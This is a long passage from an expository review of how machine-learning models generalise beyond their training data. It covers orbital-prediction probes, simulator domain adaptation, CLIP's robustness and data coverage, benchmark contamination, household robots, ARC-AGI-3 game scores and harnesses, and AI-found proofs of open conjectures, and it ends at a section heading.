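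In Newton's mechanics, the future of an orbit depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned this should treat two sequences alike if their states are alike, even in a new task. The researchers therefore created 100 small datasets, in each of which the label is a linear function of the state. They trained the network further on each dataset $D$, which gave a predictor $m_D$, and measured how closely its outputs for two sequences agree across all the datasets:

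$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb E_D\big[(m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j))^2\big].$$

They compared the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input, and the two did not match. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the gravitational force $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$ between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When the program was applied to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

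One objection is that the comparison with the oracle is uneven. A planet's acceleration is $F/m_1=Gm_2/r^2$, so its own mass cancels out and barely affects its path. The mass does affect the sun's slight wobble, but the researchers rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and even Jupiter moves our sun by only about a third of that. The network therefore had almost no way to infer a planet's mass, whereas the oracle was given it. The lack of mass information cannot be the whole explanation, since the network did have the positions and its formulas still did not capture the role of distance. However, the formulas are weak evidence, because such a search returns some formula even for predictions that are mostly noise.

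The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed one of Kepler's ellipses. A network could therefore predict the data perfectly even if it had learned only ellipses and not Newton's law of gravitation. The experiment shows that a network can predict very well without learning the underlying law, but it does not show that a network would miss the law if accurate prediction required it. It also tests transfer to new tasks, not prediction of orbits outside the training range.

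Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true ones, so the networks had kept about as much of the board state as predicting legal moves required. Networks that did better on the probe also did better on other new tasks that depend on the board, which suggests that the probe measures something useful.

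A network can recover the law of gravitation from orbital data if its design supplies part of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues did this by building Newton's laws of motion into a network. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likewise examines the transformer's inductive biases, the preferences built into its design, as a possible cause of its failure.

### Adapting industrial simulators

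If the extreme cases are missing, an engineer might try the adaptation methods that use unlabelled target inputs. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026), in *SIMSHIFT*, tested these methods on networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. The four tasks are hot rolling metal, forming sheet metal, designing an electric motor and designing a heatsink for electronics. In each, the source and target domains cover different ranges of an important design parameter, such as slab thickness. The simulator uses the same equations in both domains, so covariate shift holds exactly, but the ranges do not overlap.

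The researchers did 1,508 training runs with four alignment methods, including correlation alignment and domain-adversarial training. For each task, the table gives the error of the best adapted network and that of the same type of network without adaptation, both relative to the normal variation of the outputs.

| Task | Source error, plain | Source error, adapted | Target error, plain | Target error, adapted |
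|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.261 | 0.199 |
| Sheet metal | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Heatsink | 0.428 | 0.315 | 0.490 | 0.365 |

Adaptation reduced the target error by about a quarter in every task. But in three of the tasks the source error fell by nearly as much or more, which suggests that the alignment penalty mostly improved the network in general and did little to reduce the difference between the domains. In the motor task, plain training was already as accurate on the target as on the source. In the hot rolling task the difference was large, and after adaptation the target error was still ten times the source error. The improvements in the table are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best combination of method and selection rule by its target error.

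A lower average error did not always make a prediction more useful. For sheet metal, engineers care about the stress along a line through the middle of the sheet. Adaptation raised the error in this stress from 0.032 to 0.132.

Two of the selection rules estimate target error by re-weighting source examples, a method that carries no guarantee here because the source and target domains do not overlap. An engineer can get correct labels by running the original simulator on a few target designs, an option that a hospital may lack. This is slow, but the simulator's equations apply to thick slabs as well as thin ones. Setinek and colleagues did not test networks trained with physical constraints.

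### What separates the successes from the failures

How well the training data cover new conditions predicts a model's success only if coverage is measured in the right features. Training examples of cyclones in another ocean helped in forecasting tropical cyclones despite the different location, but examples of low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not, because other variables behaved differently around those systems. Coverage is harder to check for models trained on web-scale data than in physics, where researchers often know which quantities matter.

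Knowledge of physics can also turn a new case into a familiar one. *In-context learning as a retraining-free paradigm for constitutive modeling* describes a network that predicts the stress in a deformed material. If a new material is a thousand times stiffer than those in training, its stresses are far outside the training range, but the curve that relates stress to deformation may still have a familiar shape. The network predicts only this shape. A physical calculation then finds the force that the shape implies at the edge of the sample, and the ratio of the measured force to this one gives the scale. The method can handle stresses that differ by orders of magnitude, but scaling doesn't help if the shape of the curve is new.

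Physics can also be used to produce the missing cases. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating extreme storms with a physical model and adding them to the training data. Since most simulations never become extreme, a fast AI model could pick out those likely to. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs a physical climate model with an AI emulator for this kind of search. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, instead start from a real storm and use gradient descent to find small changes in the initial weather that would have made it extreme. Their altered version of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, follows a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and reaches a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They propose using such storms as training data, among other uses. How useful the storms are for training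 depends on whether the weather model is still realistic so far from the storms on record.

Hybrid weather models such as NeuralGCM combine learned components with the equations of atmospheric motion. The equations still apply to storms stronger than any on record, but the learned components may be unreliable there. Sun and colleagues therefore want hybrids to pass the test given to FourCastNet, in which the strongest storms are removed from training, before anyone assumes that they can extrapolate.

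## Does training on broader data remove the problem?

In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet forecast the strongest storms fairly well when its training data included such storms. This suggests that engineers could try to solve the problem by broadening the training data until few cases fall outside it.

The bound $R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)/C$, from the theory of domain adaptation, supports this. When the training data mix several domains, $C$ is at least the share of examples that come from the target domain. If a tenth of the road-sign photographs come from the snowy mountain town, and the model errs on 1% of the whole mixture, it errs on at most 10% of the town's signs. This holds even if the domains don't resemble each other. But the bound gets weaker as the mixture gets broader. With 1,000 equally common domains, an average error of 0.1% could come entirely from one domain in which the model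 is always wrong.

Broad data can therefore provide some guarantee about the domains they include, but experiments are needed to show whether they also help with other domains.

### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and measured each on an ordinary held-out test and on a shifted one. For many shifts, the two accuracies were so closely related that a straight line described them almost perfectly:

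$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_Q(f)\big)\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. One shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. On ImageNet-V2, the line fitted the results of 219 models with an $R^2$ of 0.996. For satellite images from later years, $R^2$ was 0.984.

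Whatever improves a model on the ordinary test also tends to improve it under the shift. But the models did worse on the shifted test, and more data of the same kind did not change the relationship between the two scores. When Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the models moved along the line relating the two test scores, not above it.

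The pattern has exceptions. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy at the hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. As in D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, performance on the training distribution poorly predicted performance on the shifted one.

### What lifted CLIP above the line

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was the first well-known model to rise clearly above the line. One of its two networks turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the other turns a text $t$ into a list $\psi(t)$. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web makes the two lists similar when the text is the image's caption. To classify a new image, an engineer writes one sentence $t_k$ per class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the class with the largest $\phi(x)^\top\psi(t_k)$. Researchers call this zero-shot classification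 because it needs no labelled examples for the task.

The height of a model above the line is its effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed. Let $\beta$ be the function that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy for standard ImageNet models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big).$$

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. If a standard model and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet, and then score 63% and 69% on ImageNet-V2, the CLIP model's effective robustness is the difference between the two ImageNet-V2 scores, $69-63=6$ points. A standard model that reached 69% only because it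 was also better on ImageNet would have an effective robustness of zero.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. They found that it came from the more diverse collection of training images. Miller and colleagues' result had already made the number of images an unlikely cause. To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on these texts, as CLIP was trained, and another on the usual class labels, with the same images. The network trained on texts was no more robust. They also trained a classifier without a language model on 15 million web images, labelled by searching their captions for class names, and it matched CLIP training on the same images. The way CLIP compares images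 with texts during training, and the use of sentences as class names, also made little difference.

The improvement was mostly limited to natural shifts, such as new backgrounds, viewpoints and styles. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on the other kinds of shift it tested.

### Removing the stylised images

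Training on diverse images could help in two ways. A network might learn features that identify a dog in any style, or it might simply have seen many drawings of dogs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, checked part of this by searching the training data for near-copies of test images. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1 points. This check can't separate the two explanations, because removing copies of a particular sketch still leaves millions of other sketches in the training data.

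Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole category of stylised images from CLIP's training data. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public web collection, as natural photographs, stylised images (such as paintings, sketches and clip art) or ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the other 200 million. At least 7.9% were stylised, about 16 million images. They kept 57 million others that were almost certainly photographs, trained CLIP on these alone, and compared it with CLIP models trained on the same number of images of other kinds.

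| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by stylised images | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without stylised images was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on the random sample, though slightly more accurate on photographs. The ratio of their accuracies on stylised images stayed near 0.4 for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. The strict filter also removed ambiguous images, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the model in the middle row was trained without them too and still did well.

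CLIP's success with drawings therefore came mostly, but not entirely, from having drawings in its training data. An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer stylised images to reach the same accuracy.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later tested whether training on a variety of styles prepares a model for one missing from its training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, they trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images and tested them on sketches. Models trained almost entirely on photographs reached 19.5% accuracy. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy to 30.1%, while including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. Variety in other styles therefore produced a little over two-fifths of the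 gain from direct coverage. It failed to help with quick doodles, which shared too few features with the other styles.

Partial coverage could even do harm. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model was learning to assign any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. To check, they instead added sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

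### Rare concepts and rare combinations

Even a web-sized collection covers some things far better than others. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. If a concept appears $n$ times, accuracy on it follows roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n .$$

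One CLIP model trained on 12 million captioned images was right 26% of the time for concepts with 1 to 10 training examples, and 57% of the time for those with 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in examples. At that rate, a concept with 10,000 examples would need about 90,000 more to gain another ten points.

This correlation does not prove that rarity causes the errors, because many rare concepts, such as species of snake or variants of aircraft, are also hard to tell apart. However, the trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A model that saw rare concepts more often during training did better on them than a standard model that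 had processed twice as many images. Some frequent concepts still had low accuracy, so frequency is not the only factor.

Newer models show the same pattern, though the evidence is less direct because their training data are secret. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognise an emotion better if its name is more common in books, in both English and Chinese.

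Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such models do not really generalise to concepts they have never seen, but their figures leave room for doubt. The largest model trained on LAION's 400 million images was right 60% of the time on concepts counted zero times in its training data, slightly more often than on concepts with 1 to 10 examples. The count misses many examples, because it includes an image only when both the caption and an automatic image tagger match the concept, so the model may have seen these concepts in training. Even so, the 60% figure does not support a claim that the model needs examples.

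Larger models and better data also narrow the gap. OpenAI's CLIP model with about 430 million weights scored 45% on a test of 290 of the rarest concepts and 76% on ImageNet. A model more than twice as large, trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 72% on the rare concepts and 83% on ImageNet.

Combinations are harder to cover than single concepts. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how unusual a pair of concepts is by its pointwise mutual information,

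$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)},$$

which is low when two concepts appear together less often than their separate frequencies would suggest. They generated 200,000 images of such pairs and asked CLIP to name one of the objects. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the most unusual 5% of pairs than for the most usual 5%. Because the measure corrects for how common each concept is, the gap comes from the pairing. It shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest model tested to 13.4 in the largest.

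Training on edited photographs with unusual pairs almost closed the gap on other photographs edited in the same way, but hardly changed it on the generated images. Covering every pair in training is not feasible, because Qu and Xie's list of 21,718 common words gives about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples.

### When the test is in the training data

A language model's training data can include the test itself, because developers train on web text that may contain published exam questions. A high score is then weaker evidence than it seems that the model can answer new questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They found 13.8% of the questions online, with much of the wording and the correct answer.

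A model has not necessarily memorised a question that is on the web, so they also had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword 100 other questions to refer to key people or things only indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83% to 69%, while GPT-4o's did not fall.

The rewording test is weak evidence of memorisation. An indirect reference adds a step of reasoning, which can make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, and its accuracy rose by nine points on a set of plain paraphrases, so rewording changed more than familiarity. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that familiar questions add about five points to scores in science and mathematics. They calculated this by multiplying the accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

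In their third and more informative experiment, they hid one wrong answer from each question and asked the models to supply its exact wording. On average, the models did so in 14% of cases. Knowing the subject would not normally be enough to reproduce an examiner's wording of a wrong answer, although some can be guessed, such as the missing number in a series.

### Robots, where data are scarce

Robots are a good case for seeing what happens when training data covers fewer situations, because there is no web-sized archive of robot movements. Most current research uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. By 2025 the best models succeeded in over 90% of its trials.

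*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps the tasks but changes the conditions. OpenVLA-OFT, a leading model, succeeded in 93% of trials with a new background and 89% with new lighting, but only 56% when the camera moved and 32% when the arm started from another position. An earlier model, OpenVLA, succeeded in 16% of trials across all the changes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that the high scores on the original tasks mostly reflect memorised movements.

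A year later the models are much better. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. The rate was 96% from changed starting positions, but new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. Another model, in *RoboSeed* (2026), reached 96.8% on the original tasks and 80% on 10,030 altered versions without further training. For both models, small changes still increase the failure rate about sixfold.

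Homes are a more realistic test. When Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, released its π0.5 model in 2025, it acknowledged that its earlier model and other recent ones had been tested in places much like those in their training data. In September 2026 the company Figure took robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, with no data from those homes and no further training. The robots folded towels, made beds and picked things up. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Without pretraining on Figure's large and varied dataset, but with the same hardware and task data, the success rate was 9%.

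This is strong evidence for broad data. No single task in the test made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining collection, so the robots were not just repeating one routine they had practised heavily. But the kinds of chore were familiar, and only the rooms and objects were new. A success rate of 56% is also too low for a robot to do housework unsupervised.

Robots can sometimes recombine what they have learned. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that operated unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry using a type of robot that never folds laundry in the training data. The company calls these the "first signs of compositional generalization".

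Other researchers avoid the shortage of robot data by relying on general AI models, which are trained on far broader data. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra directs a humanoid robot by choosing from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. The robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen. *OpenRUA* (2026) has an AI agent write and revise the robot's control programs while it works. On simulated tasks with several steps, the agent succeeded 26% of the time on task types found in the benchmark's training data and 28% of the time on other types. RLDX-1, a model trained on robot demonstrations, did worse on the unfamiliar types. The agent's success rate was low, but it was about the same whether or not the task type had been demonstrated.

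### Where coverage ends

For many purposes, it does not matter whether a model generalises or has trained on every kind of input it will receive. A sign reader trained on snowy signs can read them either way. Covering a known gap in the training data can also take few new examples. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model trained on many photographs needs relatively few drawings to do well on drawings. Gathering such examples is often a better use of an engineer's time than trying another adaptation method.

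Broader training data fills a gap only if someone knows about the gap or by luck. CLIP's developers found that it read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. Its training data contained almost no similar images. They described their approach as a hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", and called that assumption naive. Handwritten digits are easy to collect once somebody notices that they are missing, but nobody can collect observations of storms stronger than any on record, or photographs from a camera that hasn't been built yet.

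A changed rule is harder still, because training on old data then pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If a country gives one of its road signs a new meaning, every existing photograph of that sign is labelled with the old meaning.

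## How do recent AI systems solve problems unlike any in their training data?

In 2026, AI systems worked out the unstated rules of unfamiliar games, often in fewer moves than people needed, and proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that systems built by fitting data fail when they face a new rule.

### Games without instructions

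In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, launched a test of this ability made up of games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and resemblance to existing games, and relied only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and pursuit of a goal.

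Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered the game only if at least two of them finished every level, so one person may not be able to solve all the games.

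The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For a completed level $l$, let $a_l$ be the AI system's number of actions and $h_l$ the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. The level score is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

and an unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more. A game with five levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, scores

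$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+\dots+k}{15},\ \frac{1}{15}\sum_{l=1}^{5} l\,S_l\right).$$

An agent can finish every level and still get a low score. If it uses twice the baseline number of actions on each level, it scores 25%. A score of 7.8% could come from finishing every level with 3.6 times the baseline, or from finishing little more than the first level of each game efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

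The best model scored 0.5% on the hidden games when the test was launched, and eight months later a model scored 100%. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's list of results and Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model can remember, see and do during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while a provider adapter uses the model developer's own memory features.

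| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is a huge gain in under two months, though news reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

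### How much of the low scores came from the harness?

OpenAI staff looked through the records of play to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol could finish commercial video games but solve hardly any of these puzzles. A reasoning model writes a long private text before it answers. The official harness deleted this text after every action, leaving only the past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game almost from scratch at each move.

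OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output text. Its weights had not changed, so the lower score was partly due to the deletion of its earlier reasoning and history.

ARC Prize defended its approach in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, saying that a standard harness without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to rank models on one harness, but a low score still isn't evidence that a model cannot learn a new rule. The harness also doesn't explain the whole rise in scores during 2026. Even with both settings, Sol scored below the average human tester on the public games, while Astra reached 62.7%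 on the harder hidden games without either setting.

Astra's results also show how much the memory helped. In the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at the maximum, and TNW reports 96.7% with the effort set to none. Astra apparently used much of its long reasoning in the standard harness to recover what it had already worked out.

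Other harnesses also contain a strategy for playing. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 85.1% on the public games with such a harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95% with the same model and 99% with two of Anthropic's. They reran every game that scored below 80, with a different model or more reasoning, and kept the better result, which raises the total.

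These scores are weaker evidence of generalisation because the developers could study the public games while building their software. In an early trial, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize therefore excludes public-set scores from its official ranking. The provider adapter, by contrast, offers general memory features that any developer can use, and Astra's 99.9% came from hidden games.

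### Learning a rule by testing it

Nvidia's harness shows how an agent can learn the rules of a game without changing the weights of its model. The agent writes a small program with two parts. The first reduces the grid to the few facts that matter, such as the positions of the pieces, and the second predicts how an action changes them:

$$z=\text{encode}(\text{grid}),\qquad z'=\text{predict}(z,\text{action}).$$

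After each move, the agent compares the prediction with the new grid. Suppose that in its program, the first key moves the blue square up one cell. If the square stays put when a grey cell is above it, the agent has found an error and may add the rule that grey cells block movement. Once the predictions match the game, the agent can search for a winning sequence inside the program, without using any moves in the game, and then play it. The agents saved programs of this kind in 22 of the 25 public games.

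Astra did something similar in the hidden games, where ARC Prize observed it writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play.

Memory is essential because a single game can produce more text than a model can process at once. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. These files remain available when the agent starts a new stretch of text. Using an openly available language model on a single graphics card, the system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, with none of its weights trained on the test games.

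This is test-time adaptation, like the entropy minimisation that can make a sign reader give the same answer for every sign. But entropy minimisation changes a model based only on how confident it is, whereas feedback from a game changes it based on whether its predictions were right.

### Training on a puzzle's own examples

ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from the same foundation, uses static puzzles instead of games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. In the annual competition, systems solve hidden puzzles without internet access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score of 2025 as 24%. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%.

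One technique behind the progress on such puzzles is to train on the examples within the puzzle itself. Suppose a puzzle has $k$ example pairs, which together form the set $D$. The system hides one output at a time and trains the model to produce it from the remaining pairs:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\Big(f_\theta\big(x_i;\ D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big),\ y_i\Big).$$

Three or four pairs are very little training data, so the system adds rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of the puzzle. After brief training, it applies the adjusted model to the new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that a team called the ARChitects used this technique in 2024 to score 53.5 points on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series. The team also had the model propose several answers and ranked them by how probable each remained when the puzzle was rotated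 or mirrored.

Another technique is to write a program that performs the transformation and run it on the examples. If the program gets any example wrong, it cannot be the rule. In Frieder's system, several agents independently write and test such programs, then another agent inspects and revises the results. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

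Fitting alone raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous growth in training data, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3, which adapts to each puzzle by reasoning at length before it answers, then scored 75.7%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest language models of early 2026 did poorly on those puzzles when they had to answer without any such adaptation.

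### Rewarding solutions that pass a check

Reasoning models learn much of this skill through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For a problem $x$, the model writes a solution $y$, and a checker returns a reward $r(x,y)$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes this solution, training moves the weights in the direction

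$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\,[r(x,y)]=\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This makes the successful texts more probable, including the steps that led to the answer. The steps whose probability increases most are those that help with many kinds of problem, such as trying a small case, checking an intermediate result or abandoning a failed approach. The result is still a fitted model, but it has learned, among other things, a way of searching that it can apply to a problem whose answer appears nowhere in its training data.

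*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this works only where the underlying model knows enough about the domain and the domain provides exact feedback, and that AI reasoning is therefore tied to knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. The September results weaken this claim, since Astra learned games whose mechanics ARC Prize had kept hidden. They do not refute it, because the games use basic notions that a model could have learned in training, and the games report when a level is complete.

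### Proofs of open conjectures

Some mathematical problems have solutions that cannot have been in any system's training data. One example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables, each with one of $k$ possible colours, and constraints on pairs of variables. Under each constraint, the colour of either variable determines the colour of the other.

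If some colouring satisfies every constraint, finding one is easy. Try each colour for a first variable and follow the constraints from there, since they fix the colours of all the variables connected to it. The conjecture concerns games in which a few constraints have to fail. For every $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there should be a number of colours $k$ for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

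- games in which some colouring satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints, and
- games in which no colouring satisfies more than a share $\varepsilon$.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture has wide consequences for approximation. One concerns the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

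OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026, together with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it that month in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such a proof is hard to describe as a lookup of something in the training data or a light variation on it. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

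There are other such successes. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that any network that stays connected after losing any one link has a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

A reliable checker changes what counts as good performance. Suppose that each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

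$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which is 99.3% for $p=1\%$ and $n=500$. The system is wrong 99% of the time, but the checker rejects the failures and the one correct proof is as good as any other. A car's sign reader has to act on its first answer, so its average error is what matters. One proof is enough to refute the claim that a fitted model can never go beyond known results, but it does not reveal the success rate on open problems in general. Here ARC-AGI-3 is more informative, since every extra action lowers the score.

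### What the feedback changes

The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation rely on two target tasks that give the learner identical data but require opposite answers. A player of an unfamiliar game, however, can get new data by acting, and the result of each action depends on the game's actual rule. If two candidate rules predict different results for pressing a key, the player can decide between them by pressing it once.

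The gain can be large. If a player starts with $N$ possible rules, and can always find an action for which half of the remaining rules predict one result and half another, the number of actions needed is about

$$\log_2 N .$$

A million possible rules would take 20 actions.

This works only if the true rule, or something close to it, is among the candidates and the player can find actions that distinguish them. Training on past data helps with both, because someone who knows about walls, keys and gravity considers sensible rules first. ARC Prize designed its games around such notions, so people and models already know many of the ingredients even though the rules are new. The systems still draw on their training data to propose rules, then use the new task to reject the wrong ones.

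The games are also forgiving, because their rules do not change without notice, the display is accurate, and a mistake wastes at most a few actions or forces a restart. Mathematics is even more favourable, because the same rules of logic apply to solved and unsolved problems, and a proof checker works equally well on both. A sepsis model that gives a warning at a new hospital has none of these advantages. Feedback on the warning comes later, if at all, and depends on what the doctors did in the meantime.

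### The study that called reasoning a mirage

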